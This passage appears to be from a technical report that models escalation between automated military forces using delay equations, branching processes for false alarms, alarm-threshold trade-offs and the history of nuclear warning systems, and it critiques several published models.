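Hill's limit on the delay was three times as long as the correct one. Faria and Martynyuk show that, at the critical delay, an oscillation advances through an angle of π/2 during τ, whereas Hill's figure corresponds to 3π/2. They call this a minor mistake, but for a = 1 and k = 0.8, an engineer using Hill's limit would accept any delay up to 2.6 seconds when the true limit is 0.87 seconds.

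For equal sides, the formula becomes much simpler, and the derivation also shows what kind of instability appears. As before, let X and Y be the two sides' deviations from their settled levels. Their sum, S = X + Y, measures a joint rise or fall. Their difference, D = X − Y, measures a seesaw, in which one side is above its settled level while the other is below. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives:

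dS/dt = −(a − k) S(t − τ)

dD/dt = −(a + k) D(t − τ)

Each quantity's behavior depends only on its coefficient multiplied by the delay. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the known thresholds for this product. Below 1/e (about 0.37), a disturbance fades without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it oscillates but still fades. Above π/2, the oscillations grow.

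The seesaw disturbance has the larger coefficient, so it becomes unstable at a shorter delay, τ_c = π/(2(a + k)). With a = 1 and k = 0.8, that delay is 0.87 seconds. A joint disturbance stays stable until the delay reaches π/(2(a − k)), or 7.9 seconds, nine times as long.

At a delay of one second, the seesaw, in which one side rises as the other falls, doubles in size about every seven seconds, while any joint rise dies away. In the example where both sides settle at five engagements per minute, if A is at six and B at four, then about two seconds later A is at four and B at six, or slightly beyond. The swings widen until one side is at ten and the other at zero, but the total stays at ten. For equal sides, Faria and Martynyuk's general formula for the shape of the first oscillation also makes B's deviation the exact opposite of A's.

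### Do slow decisions make peace impossible?

Faria and Martynyuk draw a sweeping political conclusion from their result: whatever the two sides want, there is "a threshold of reaction time, beyond which peace is impossible". Their delay includes the time for intelligence, parliamentary debates and factory construction.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion for automated forces. The threshold exists only because the model delays each side's restraint. If each side restrains itself according to its own current activity, kl < ab is enough for stability at any reaction delay.

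A pair of forces can remain stable even if each force's restraint is somewhat delayed. Suppose each force reads its own activity σ seconds late and the other's τ seconds late. If aσ and bσ are both at most 1/2, the earlier argument comparing the magnitudes of the two sides of the equation still holds, and a pair with kl < ab is stable for every τ. With a = b = 1 per second, such a pair therefore has no critical reaction time if each force counts its own engagements within half a second.

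The growth past the threshold also differs from an arms race or a flash war. Faria and Martynyuk at one point describe the system as breaking into an irreversible race, but for equal sides the first instability is a seesaw that leaves the total level of activity unchanged. A seesaw at ten engagements per minute could still be dangerous, since each peak may be high enough to trigger a stronger response, but the linear equations don't include that effect.

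They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a system risks getting out of control once the product of its response intensity and delay exceeds 1/e, a figure taken from a condition that one of their proofs requires. For the equal pair above, this threshold is a delay of 0.20 seconds. The seesaw starts to swing at that point, but the swings still fade for delays between 0.20 and 0.87 seconds.

Late restraint is more plausible for governments, whose cuts can take years to carry out, than for a single machine that records its own shots as it fires. It could still arise in a drone swarm if jamming delays the drones' reports of their shots and the network's count of its own activity falls out of date.

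In such a force, extra speed can destabilise a pair with R below 1. Multiplying all the coefficients by ten divides the critical delay by ten, from 0.87 to 0.087 seconds. An upgrade that made both forces respond ten times faster but left their internal reports half a second late would make a stable pair unstable.

### What happens to the swings

The linear equations can't show what happens once the swings are large, because their size then depends on how responses bend at high levels. Faria and Martynyuk analysed this for delays close to the critical value, for responses whose curves have no quadratic term. Up to a choice of time unit, the amplitude r of the swings follows:

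dr/dt = K₁(τ − τ_c)r + K₂r³

K₁ is always positive, so small swings grow once τ exceeds τ_c. If K₂ is negative, the cubic term stops the growth and the pair settles into a regular cycle, which Faria and Martynyuk call a soft crisis. If K₂ is positive, the result is what they call a hard crisis, in which nothing in the equation limits the swings. In the hard case, a large enough disturbance can also grow when τ is slightly below τ_c, even though small ones fade.

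In the political interpretation, the outcome depends on whether hostility levels off or accelerates as arsenals grow. For two equal forces, the formula gives engineers a usable criterion. The oscillation is soft if each side's reaction to the other flattens out at high levels, and hard if each side's restraint becomes disproportionately strong at high levels. Strong restraint has this effect because the force measures its own activity late, so a stronger correction overshoots further. This may surprise a designer, who might well add such restraint as a safety measure.

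Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side are a familiar example of delayed correction. Kish (2016), in *Oscillations in two-person avoidance control*, simulated this encounter with two lanes and a fixed delay for each walker. With equal delays, the walkers switched lanes together until they collided. In one setting, if one walker reacted at least 25% sooner than the other, the slower one never had to move. A walker who stops or speaks also ends the oscillation.

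Unlike the two sides of the seesaw, Kish's walkers swing together and move in sudden steps, so the finding about unequal delays may not apply to the seesaw. The finding about stopping does apply. If A holds its activity constant during a seesaw with a one-second delay, the only changing influence on B is its own delayed restraint. The product of coefficient and delay is then 1, below the limit of 1.57, so B settles.

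### A supervisor who brakes by degrees

Suppose now that the pair is running away and that a supervisor on each side tries to hold it. Take k = l = 1.2 and a = b = 1 with no reaction delay, so that a joint disturbance z grows at p = 0.2 per second. Each supervisor reduces their own force's activity in proportion to what they see, but the reduction takes effect T seconds late:

dz/dt = pz − cz(t − T)

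The constant c is the strength of the brake. If the delay T were zero, any brake stronger than p would stop the growth. With a delay of ten seconds, activity grows 7.4-fold between when a supervisor sees it and when the brake takes effect, so the brake must be about 7.4 times as strong as one based on a current reading. Once the growth stops, the same brake is far too strong. It keeps pushing activity down for ten seconds after the level has fallen, because the supervisor is still acting on the peak. Real activity can't fall below zero, so the exchange may stop altogether, but if a provocation remains, the exchange starts again once the brake lifts.

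Hayes worked out the exact limits in 1950, and Nishiguchi gives another proof. The brake holds the runaway if and only if pT is below 1 and c is between p and θ/(T sin θ). Here θ is the angle between 0 and π for which θ cot θ = pT. At the upper limit of c, the swings neither grow nor fade, and θ is the angle by which their phase advances during T. Since θ cot θ is always below 1, no brake of this kind works if pT is 1 or more.

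With p = 0.2 and a delay of one second, the brake can have any strength between 0.2 and 1.45 per second. At four seconds, the range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.28, and at five seconds no strength works. Supervisors won't know exactly how strongly an order will reduce activity. For the brake to work at anywhere from half to twice its intended strength, the upper limit must be at least four times the lower one. This requires pT to be below 0.34, so supervisors would have to act within 1.7 seconds.

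Equivalently, a supervisor can hold a runaway by gradual adjustment only if T is less than 1.44 times the runaway's doubling time. Someone who needs three minutes to react could therefore manage an exchange only if it takes more than about two minutes to double. If a = 1 per second on both sides, k can be at most 1.0056 and R at most 1.011, barely above the value of 1 at which a runaway begins. For the slow forces whose officers pass orders by radio, with a = 0.001 per second, three minutes would be enough even if each side returned 6.5 units of activity for every one it received, a loop gain of 42. Very aggressive rules may therefore be survivable under human supervision when people carry them out at human speed, but become unmanageable when software carries them out.

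A more sophisticated brake could use how fast activity is rising to predict its present level. In principle, such a brake can contain a runaway even if pT is above 1, but it becomes extremely sensitive to errors in what the supervisor sees. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain this limit with the example of a person balancing a stick on their palm. The stick's fall grows exponentially at a rate p, and the person's eyes and muscles respond after a delay T of about 0.3 seconds. Leong and Doyle prove that any linear controller must amplify measurement noise at some frequency by a factor of at least e^(pT).

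For a light stick with an effective length of one metre, p is about 3.1 per second and this minimum is 2.6. At a quarter of that length, p doubles and the minimum rises to 6.6, which fits the experience that short sticks are harder to balance. The minimum rises further if the person looks too far down the stick. For two forces with p = 0.2 per second and supervisors who need a minute to react, the minimum is about 163,000, so errors far too small to notice on a display would drive the exchange up and down.

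### Cutting the exchange off

A supervisor can instead order a complete stop. This order doesn't depend on an accurate reading of the current level, so the limit on pT no longer applies. Activity grows by a factor of e^(pT) before the order takes effect, then falls. If A stops completely, it no longer provokes B, and B's activity returns to the level its own constant push sustains. In the example, the excess above that level halves every 0.7 seconds.

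The table compares both methods for the runaway with k = 1.2 and for a much milder one with k = 1.02, where p is 0.02 per second and R is 1.04. The fourth column also gives the smallest possible noise amplification for a linear brake.

| Growth rate p (per second) | T | pT | Growth before a cut-off acts, e^(pT) | Can a proportional brake hold the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 s | 0.2 | 1.2 times | Yes, with strength 0.2 to 1.45 per second |
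| 0.2 | 10 s | 2 | 7.4 times | No |
| 0.2 | 60 s | 12 | 163,000 times | No |
| 0.02 | 1 s | 0.02 | 1.02 times | Yes, with strength 0.02 to 1.56 per second |
| 0.02 | 10 s | 0.2 | 1.2 times | Yes, with strength 0.02 to 0.145 per second |
| 0.02 | 60 s | 1.2 | 3.3 times | No |

The two methods differ most in the middle of the range. At p = 0.2 and T = 10, or p = 0.02 and T = 60, attempts to moderate the exchange fail, while a cut-off ends it at a few times its original level. At p = 0.2 and T = 60, the cut-off comes too late to matter.

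Governments faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 epidemic, when infections grew exponentially and test results arrived days late. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a delayed model to outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK. He used it to compare suppression, which imposes drastic measures once reported cases reach a set level, with mitigation, which continually adjusts milder measures to keep cases on a planned path. Casella found that suppression could work if it was early and strong enough, but that mitigation was infeasible when the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, was significantly above one.

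Suppression still allowed a large overshoot. Reported active cases peaked at about eight times their level when the decision was made in Italy and ten times in France, partly because people stayed ill for weeks after infections had begun to fall. An order to stop doesn't recall missiles already in flight, so a cut-off between two forces would also overshoot, though by less. Casella warned that politicians without training in mathematical modelling might underestimate the overshoot and act too late.

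By the same calculation, a supervisor who wants to keep activity below a chosen maximum must order the stop when activity reaches that maximum divided by e^(pT). Suppose the maximum is 100 engagements per minute and p is 0.2 per second. A supervisor who needs ten seconds must decide at 13.5 engagements per minute. One who needs a minute must decide before there is any exchange to notice, when the rate is equivalent to one engagement every 27 hours.

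## Sensing noise and false alarms

The calculations so far assumed that each force reads the other correctly, though sometimes late. Sensing noise, which set off the incident in the strait, introduces errors into these readings. Small errors occur all the time and make activity fluctuate around its settled level. A false alarm is a single large error that can start an exchange when none was under way.

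### Small errors in a stable pair

Take two identical sides with k below a, and add to each of Richardson's equations a random push that changes from moment to moment and averages zero. Let z be the average of the two sides' deviations from the settled level. Without noise, z shrinks at the rate a − k. Over a short time dt, this shrinkage lowers the variance V (the average of z²) by 2(a − k)V dt, while the random pushes raise it by s² dt, where s measures their strength. The two effects balance when:

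V = s²/[2(a − k)]

In the table, a is 1 per second. The pushes would give each side's activity a standard deviation of one engagement per minute if the other side never reacted.

| k | Loop gain R | Variance of the common level | Standard deviation (engagements per minute) | Disturbance halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 s |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 s |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.2 | 14 s |

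The variance and the halving time both grow in proportion to 1/(a − k), so a pair that varies more around its settled level also takes longer to return to it. Physicists call this critical slowing down. It affects only joint rises and falls. The variance of the seesaw depends on a + k and hardly changes between the three rows.

The table assumes pushes of the same size in every row, but an error in reading the other side's activity is multiplied by the reaction coefficient k before it affects the force's own activity. If the sensors are equally noisy in all three pairs, the pushes are proportional to k, and the variances are in the ratio 1 : 6.4 : 36 instead of 1 : 2.5 : 10. Raising k therefore makes a force both more sensitive to its own sensing errors and slower to recover from them.

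These errors can't make a stable pair unstable, because they don't change R. They may help an analyst estimate R. For identical sides with independent errors, the correlation between the two activity levels equals k/a, so records from a quiet night could show how close a pair is to the boundary. But the estimate would be too high if something else, such as passing ships, provoked both sides at once. It would also be least reliable near the boundary, where it matters most, because a minute of records from the pair with k = 0.95 contains only about three independent readings.

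### When the size of the response varies

Noise can also change how strongly a side responds. In *Dynamics and Stability under Iterated Sanctions and Counter-sanctions*, Fradkov (2022) modelled two opponents that impose sanctions in successive packages. If their latest packages have sizes v and w, the next ones have sizes αw and βv, where α and β are response ratios. After one round trip, each package is αβ times as large as before, so the packages shrink if and only if the loop gain, q = αβ, is below 1.

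Unlike Richardson's countries, Fradkov's opponents react to the latest change in pressure and ignore its total level. The model also has no decay term, so the sanctions already in force remain even when q is below 1 and new packages dwindle to nothing.

Fradkov then let α and β vary at random from one package to the next, with standard deviations σx and σy and no correlation between the two sides. The average square of a package now shrinks on each round trip if and only if:

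(α² + σx²)(β² + σy²) < 1

Suppose both average ratios are 0.8. The left side is 0.41 without variation and exactly 1 with a standard deviation of 0.6 on each side. With a standard deviation of 0.7 it is 1.28, so the average squared package size grows even though the average package size shrinks to 0.64 of its previous value on each round trip.

Both can happen if, for example, each response is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.5 times the size of the action that provoked it. The average is then 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.7. Most exchanges shrink to almost nothing very quickly, and after ten round trips only about one in 5,000 is larger than when it began. But about one in a million consists entirely of strong responses and reaches 3,300 times its original size, and these exchanges account for most of the average squared size. Fradkov's second criterion therefore tests for rare, very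 large exchanges, which is sensible if damage grows faster than the size of the exchange.

Fradkov concludes that an opponent can always stabilise the exchange by lowering its own response ratio if the ratios are fixed, but not always if they vary. This follows from his criterion. If B always returns 1.5 and A lowers its average response to zero while its standard deviation stays at 0.7, the left side of the criterion is still 1.10. A would have to make its responses more consistent as well as weaker. Fradkov also claims that stability requires σx² + σy² to be below 1, but this doesn't follow. With average ratios of 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.8, that sum is 1.28, but the left side of the criterion is 0.42.

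Fradkov also infers that both opponents are equally responsible for stability, because α and β enter q in the same way. The formula shows only that a 10% cut by either side has the same effect, not which side should make the cut when one returns 0.5 and the other 1.8. He did not estimate α or β from real sanctions.

### False alarms as a branching process

A false alarm and the first few responses to it are discrete events, so a branching process can describe them. Each event triggers a random number of responses on the other side, and each of those triggers its own responses. The branching number, n, is the average number of responses per event. For two identical sides, n plays the same role as the response ratio k/a, so R is n².

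If n is below 1, a false alarm leads on average to this many events, including the alarm itself:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

At n = 0.8, the average is five events, the same total as in the geometric series for two response ratios of 0.8. If each side's sensors produce one false alarm an hour, the two forces together carry out ten actions an hour with no real cause.

But few incidents are close to this average. Suppose the number of responses follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when there are many independent opportunities to respond, each with a small probability. At n = 0.8, 45% of false alarms trigger no response, while about 1% lead to fifty events or more. The standard deviation of the total is ten events, twice the average. At n = 0.95, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is 87.

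If n is above 1, the average total is infinite, but an individual exchange can still die out early by luck. Let u be the probability that a false alarm runs away. It fails to do so only if every response it triggers also fails to, which for Poisson responses gives:

u = 1 − e^(−nu)

At n = 1.1 the solution is u = 0.176, so about 18% of false alarms run away. Most chains end within a few steps because a third of all events trigger nothing. An incident that begins with several events at once is more dangerous. If B misreads the turns of four drones as four separate attacks, the exchange dies out only if all four chains do, and the probability of a runaway is 54%.

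The branching number determines whether a runaway is possible and, if it is, the false-alarm rate determines how long it will probably be before one starts. With n = 1.1 and one false alarm an hour on each side, the average wait is 2.8 hours. Better sensors that cut the rate to one a month on each side would extend the wait to 2.8 months.

### What a clean record shows

If 18% of false alarms run away, the probability that five in a row die out is 0.38. Two forces with an unstable pair of rules could easily get through their first five incidents, and their commanders might take this as proof that the rules work. The table gives the same calculation for other branching numbers. The last column shows how many harmless incidents must occur in a row before the probability of such a record falls below 5%.

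| Branching number n | False alarms that run away | Probability that five in a row die out | Clean incidents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9% | 0.61 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.38 | 16 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 0.15 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 0.01 | 4 |

A clean record therefore rules out a very aggressive pair fairly soon, but not one slightly above the boundary. Studying the harmless incidents more closely wouldn't help much. With Poisson responses, the incidents that die out at n = 1.1 have exactly the same distribution of sizes, with an average of about eleven events, as all incidents in a stable pair with n = 0.906.

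The Poisson assumption may make the evidence look stronger than it is, because air defences often fire in salvos. If each event triggers nothing 90% of the time and a salvo of eleven responses 10% of the time, n is again 1.1, but only about 2% of false alarms run away, and five in a row die out with probability 0.91. Runaways are rarer than under the Poisson assumption, but they start with a much bigger jump.

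Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied the risk of nuclear war, faced the same difficulty with a single record. He points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that 66 years without a nuclear war provide little evidence about the rate at which deterrence fails. If the risk were 1% a year, the probability of 66 years without a nuclear war would be about 0.51, and if it were 0.1% a year, about 0.94. Cutting the risk tenfold therefore less than doubles the probability of the observed history. Estimates of n for financial markets are better supported, because trading records contain millions of events.

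### Where to set the alarm

A designer can make false alarms rarer, at a price. Suppose a sensor produces one reading per second. Normal behaviour by the other side gives an average reading of zero, an attack gives an average of d, and random errors with standard deviation s affect both. The software averages m readings and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold c. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then:

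probability of a false alarm = 1 − Φ(c√m/s)

probability of a missed attack = Φ((c − d)√m/s)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A higher c makes false alarms rarer and missed attacks more common. A larger m can reduce both, because averaging cancels errors, but each decision then takes m seconds. The table shows the result for d = 3 and s = 1.

| Rule | False alarms | Attacks missed at each decision | Time per decision |
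|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, c = 2 | 82 an hour | 16% | 1 s |
| One reading, c = 4 | one every 9 hours | 84% | 1 s |
| Two independent sensors, both above 2 | 1.9 an hour | 29% | 1 s |
| Average of four readings, c = 2 | one every 35 hours | 2.3% | 4 s |
| Average of nine readings, c = 1.5 | one a month | 3 in a million | 9 s |

Compared with the first rule, using nine readings cuts false alarms by a factor of about 60,000 and almost eliminates missed attacks. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in the extra eight seconds, which is much of the width of the strait. The delay wouldn't cause runaway escalation between two forces that follow Richardson's equations with kl < ab, but the force that waits could lose its drones.

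Averaging also fails when errors persist. The sunlight reflected off clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 was still there at the next reading, so nine readings would have been hardly better than one. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more against such errors, because sunlight that triggers a false alarm in an infrared detector won't trigger one in a radar.

Neither method does much once an exchange has started. When A's interceptors take off in response to a false alarm, B's sensors detect real aircraft, and better sensors detect them more reliably. Filtering makes the initial false alarm rarer but doesn't stop each force from responding to the other's responses. To reduce n, the designer has to change how the force responds to correct readings, for example by adding a dead zone, a range of provocation that it ignores.

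The best threshold also depends on how likely an attack is. For a single reading, the threshold that minimises the expected loss is:

c = d/2 + (s²/d) ln[(1 − P)F/(PM)]

P is the probability that an attack is under way, F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed attack. Suppose the best threshold for these values is c = 4 in peacetime, and a crisis makes an attack about 1,000 times more likely. The best threshold then falls by ln(1,000)/3, or 2.3, to 1.7, and false alarms rise from one every nine hours to about 160 an hour. Careful designers on both sides would have good reason to make this change, and they would make it in the same crisis, when the other side is also more likely to respond.

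The formula is incomplete because F should include the other side's response to the false alarm. If n is close to 1, each false alarm leads to many more events, and a designer who counts only the first wasted interceptor will set the threshold too low.

### Coupled nuclear warning systems

Analysts of nuclear war studied two coupled warning systems decades before anyone wrote about drone swarms. A page from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, describes the feedback loop. One side receives a false alarm and raises its readiness while it checks. The other side detects this and takes precautions. The first side's sensors then detect those precautions, which seem to confirm the original alarm. The precautions are real, but they aren't independent evidence because the false alarm led to them.

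This loop is the main subject of *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken's chapter in *Breakthrough* (1988). He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had each tied their warning systems closely to their weapons, and could watch each other so well that their forces had in some respects become one system. One side's precautions could look like threats to the other and raise its alert level, as the mobilisations of 1914 had done. He described those mobilisations as ratchets that could move only towards war. In Richardson's terms, a ratchet has a decay coefficient of zero.

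Bracken's examples show how far a small error could spread within one side. In 1979, an operator's mistake sent out a false message that the United States was under attack, and ten fighters took off from three bases. In 1980, the failure of a 46-cent computer chip led crews to ready about a hundred B-52 bombers, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. Bracken knew of no Soviet response to either alarm, so both are evidence of close coupling within the US forces, not of a loop between the two sides.

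A case from April 1978 did involve both sides. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the US east coast, and the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. The submarines soon withdrew, and the exchange ended after one response. Bracken worried that an exchange might not end this way during a full alert, when commanders have removed many of the usual checks. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how strongly either side would respond.

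Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from a strategic alarm to a launch, comparing the time needed to check the alarm with the time available before leaders had to act. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, a policy of firing before the incoming missiles land. Using data from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, they estimated that under this policy a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

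*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents the most detailed of these models, which follows the stages of the US procedure. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a missile display conference, where operators check it. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, a threat assessment conference follows, and if confidence is high, the president joins a missile attack conference. In the model, false signals arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each passes to the next stage with some probability. For each type of signal, the arrival rate is multiplied by the probabilities of passing every stage, and the sum of these products is the expected number of mistaken launches per year.

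During a crisis, one unresolved signal may be enough to lead to a launch. If operators need y minutes on average to resolve a signal and leaders must decide within w minutes, Barrett and colleagues put the probability that it is still unresolved at the deadline at e^(−w/y). Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. For a US launch on warning, the most likely w is about 20 minutes if the signal suggests land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes if it suggests submarine missiles. With these values, 0.3% of land-based missile signals and 40% of submarine missile signals would remain unresolved. For Russia, w is effectively zero if the signal suggests a submarine attack, so operators would have no time to resolve it.

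With these values, the result is sensitive to decision time. The United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, with an average of 143. At that average rate, there would be about twelve in a 30-day crisis. The probability that at least one stayed unresolved would be about 4% if every signal suggested land-based missiles and 99% if every signal suggested submarine missiles. In the full model, keeping both countries' submarines far from each other's coasts cut the median annual risk of a mistaken launch from 0.009 to 0.003.

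That median of 0.009 comes with a mean of 0.02 and a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.07, which spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range is wide partly because some inputs have almost no data behind them. No leader is known to have faced a missile attack conference or its equivalent during a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treated every probability of launch between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which amounts to assuming an average of one half. Their check against history is weak because the 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, can rule out only an annual risk above 0.08 at 95% confidence.

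Their crisis rules also include an error much like the one B made when it counted two jammed interceptors as shot down. NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated such a failure as a positive sign of attack. Jamming raised the same concern. When a force treats a lost signal as a sign of attack, its own breakdowns cause false alarms, and an opponent that jams as a precaution causes them unintentionally.

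Independent errors can also coincide. Bracken recounts that US commanders received four alarming reports on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The jets reported over Turkey were swans, the hundred Soviet fighters reported over Syria were a smaller escort for Syria's president, the British bomber reported shot down there had suffered a mechanical failure, and the Soviet fleet reported moving through the Dardanelles was on a scheduled exercise. Because the reports arrived together, they looked like parts of one plan.

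The frequency of chance overlaps grows with the square of the signal rate. At 143 signals a year that take 3.5 minutes each to resolve, one signal arrives while another is still open about once every seven years. If a crisis made signals ten times as frequent, overlaps would be a hundred times as frequent, or about fourteen a year. Two forces on alert produce more signals for each other to misread, so overlaps would become more frequent as activity increased.

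Barrett and colleagues leave that effect out of their estimates. They add the two countries' false alarms together as independent events and take the probability of a crisis as given, so a US alert never makes a Russian alarm more likely. In branching terms, their model counts only first events and sets n between the countries to zero. Bracken describes the feedback but doesn't quantify it. If each alert caused half an alert on the other side on average, there would be twice as many alerts as without feedback, but neither work provides a way to estimate the actual average.

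### What is public about false-alarm rates

The best public figures are more than forty years old. Phillips reports in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* that US warning staff held 3,703 routine conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, 148 to evaluate possible attacks and five to assess a threat. Each stage removed more than 95% of the cases that reached it. Bracken gives about 1,500 false alarms for 1979 to 1982, but the four highest annual counts of missile display conferences in Barrett and colleagues' data total only 808. The two totals must cover different kinds of event, and a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless its author says which stage it refers to.

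NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. In the same period, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair wrote a study of launch on warning and problems of command and control. The Pentagon classified it very highly, and the National Security Archive (2019) could not locate it.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) shows how the US military balances detection against false reports but does not give the results. It examines a 2011 instruction on missile warning that the US government released with redactions in 2018. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the balance but "can never" eliminate false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States itself must be unambiguous. For short-range missiles in a regional conflict, commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which accepts more false reports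 in exchange for speed. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a report, and in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

This is the same shift as in the threshold formula, and it happens in the systems closest to automated defence. Hayes notes that regional ground stations can feed satellite warnings directly into the data links that local forces use. He also lists the instruction's ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning, but censors removed their content, and the released version gives no false-alarm rates. The instruction dates from 2011, so newer procedures may have replaced it.

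False alarms of this kind still occur. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes how a Russian exercise set off a missile warning at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. Staff cancelled the warning once they recognised the exercise. The sensors had detected real launches, but the launches were misinterpreted.

Even a published false-alarm rate for a modern air-defence system would give only part of the information needed to model two automated forces. Engineers usually measure false alarms against clutter, weather and friendly aircraft. The model should use the rate against an opponent that is jamming, manoeuvring and reacting to the system under test, which neither side can measure alone.

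## Thresholds and ceilings in the response

Richardson's equations leave out the thresholds and ceilings that real forces have. Adding both makes the graph of response against provocation S-shaped, nearly flat for small provocations, steep in the middle and flat again near the ceiling.

### A pair with two stable levels

The following pair has a response of this shape:

dx/dt = −x + 5y²/(y² + 4)

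dy/dt = −y + 5x²/(x² + 4)

Activity is in engagements per minute and time in seconds. Both decay coefficients are 1 per second, as in most of the earlier examples, and the fraction replaces the reaction term ky. The table shows the level at which A's activity settles if B holds its activity steady.

| B's activity | A's response | Response per unit received |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
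| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.48 |

When both sides react, they can settle only at equal levels. If A settled below B, B would receive less than A does and so would respond less, which contradicts B being higher. Setting x = y and dx/dt = 0 gives x = 0 or x² − 5x + 4 = 0, so the rest points are 0, 1 and 4.

Near a rest point, whether a small disturbance grows or fades depends on the slope of the response curve, which is 40y/(y² + 4)². The slope is 0 at the rest point y = 0, 1.6 at y = 1 and 0.4 at y = 4. Multiplying the two sides' slopes gives local loop gains of 0, 2.56 and 0.16. Small disturbances therefore fade around 0 and 4 but grow around 1.

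For a disturbance that both sides share, the two equations reduce to one:

dx/dt = −x(x − 1)(x − 4)/(x² + 4)

The right side is negative between 0 and 1 and positive between 1 and 4. If both sides start at 0.9 engagements per minute, activity falls to 0.1 in 5.5 seconds. If both start at 1.1, it climbs to 3.9 in ten seconds and then stays close to 4. If A jumps while B is inactive, A has to reach about 1.9 to set off the full exchange, so the combined activity needed is nearly the same as when both sides start at equal levels.

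A loop gain measured near rest can therefore be zero in a pair that a large shock would send into a full exchange. An engineer who tests one of these forces with a steady input of 0.1 gets almost no response and might conclude that the loop gain is negligible. The danger appears only in tests with inputs above 1. Applying the small-gain theorem would also identify the risk, because the largest response per unit of input is 1.25 on each side, and the product of 1.56 is too high to guarantee that an exchange dies out.

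### Why the exchange outlasts its trigger

Suppose something outside the exchange, such as a stream of civilian aircraft that both sides misread, adds a constant term g to each equation. As g rises from zero, both sides at first settle at a slightly higher level. At g = 0.21 this low level disappears and activity climbs to 4.3. If the aircraft then leave and g returns to zero, activity falls only to 4, because each side is now responding to the other.

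If only g changed, it would have to fall below −0.55 for the pair to return to low activity. For any g between −0.55 and 0.21, the same two programs under the same conditions may be almost inactive or fully active, depending on what happened earlier. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

A brief trigger can start an exchange that sustains itself. With g = 0.3 on both sides, activity takes seven seconds to rise from zero to 1, and above that level the exchange continues without the trigger. If the trigger stops after five seconds, the activity fades. A run of false alarms could last long enough to start such an exchange.

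The exchange ends if activity drops below the boundary, even briefly. If A stops completely, B's activity falls from 4 to below 1.9 in about 0.7 seconds. If A then lets its software respond again, both sides return to rest. In the linear runaway with k = l = 1.2, the same pause would only delay the growth, because any remaining activity would start it again. Even with a boundary, a pause works only if B stands down when nothing provokes it, without waiting for an officer to reset it.

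A large enough loss of capacity has the same effect. Replacing the 5 in both equations with a ceiling M turns the rest-point equation into x² − Mx + 4 = 0, which has no real solution when M is below 4. The upper state then disappears and every exchange dies out. If only A's ceiling falls, it has to fall below about 3.2 for this to happen.

Smith describes a similar possibility in arms races between nations. If military technology has increasing returns, there may be several equilibria, and arms control might move two rivals from one with high levels of arms to one with low levels. The linear Richardson model has only one equilibrium, so an agreement that left its coefficients and constants unchanged could not have a lasting effect.

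### Magazines, launch rates and bandwidth

A force's magazine, its stock of ready ammunition, limits the total number of shots it can fire. If each side in the linear runaway has 60 interceptors, uses one per engagement and starts at one engagement per minute, a growth rate of 0.2 per second empties both magazines after 33 seconds. Doubling the magazines would extend the exchange by only 3.5 seconds, because by then each side is firing twelve times a second.

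A maximum launch rate limits how fast the magazine empties. If each side can launch at most one interceptor per second, it reaches that rate after 20 seconds and runs out after 76. With or without the limit, all 60 interceptors are gone before a supervisor who needs three minutes can act. But in the S-shaped pair, both sides settle at four engagements per minute, and 60 interceptors would last about 15 minutes. The same supervisor could stop that exchange after each side had used about a dozen.

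The feedback ends if either side runs out of interceptors. If A has 60 and B has 120, A runs out first, and B's activity then decays because nothing is provoking it. B still has about half its interceptors and A can no longer defend itself, so B's commanders may be tempted to attack even though the automated exchange is over.

Jammers and cyber weapons don't run out of ammunition in the same way. Transmitter power, the number of channels they can use and the number of targets their computers can follow limit their rate of activity but not the total. Two jamming networks could therefore remain at an upper rest point like the one at 4 until someone switched them off.

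### When losses calm an exchange

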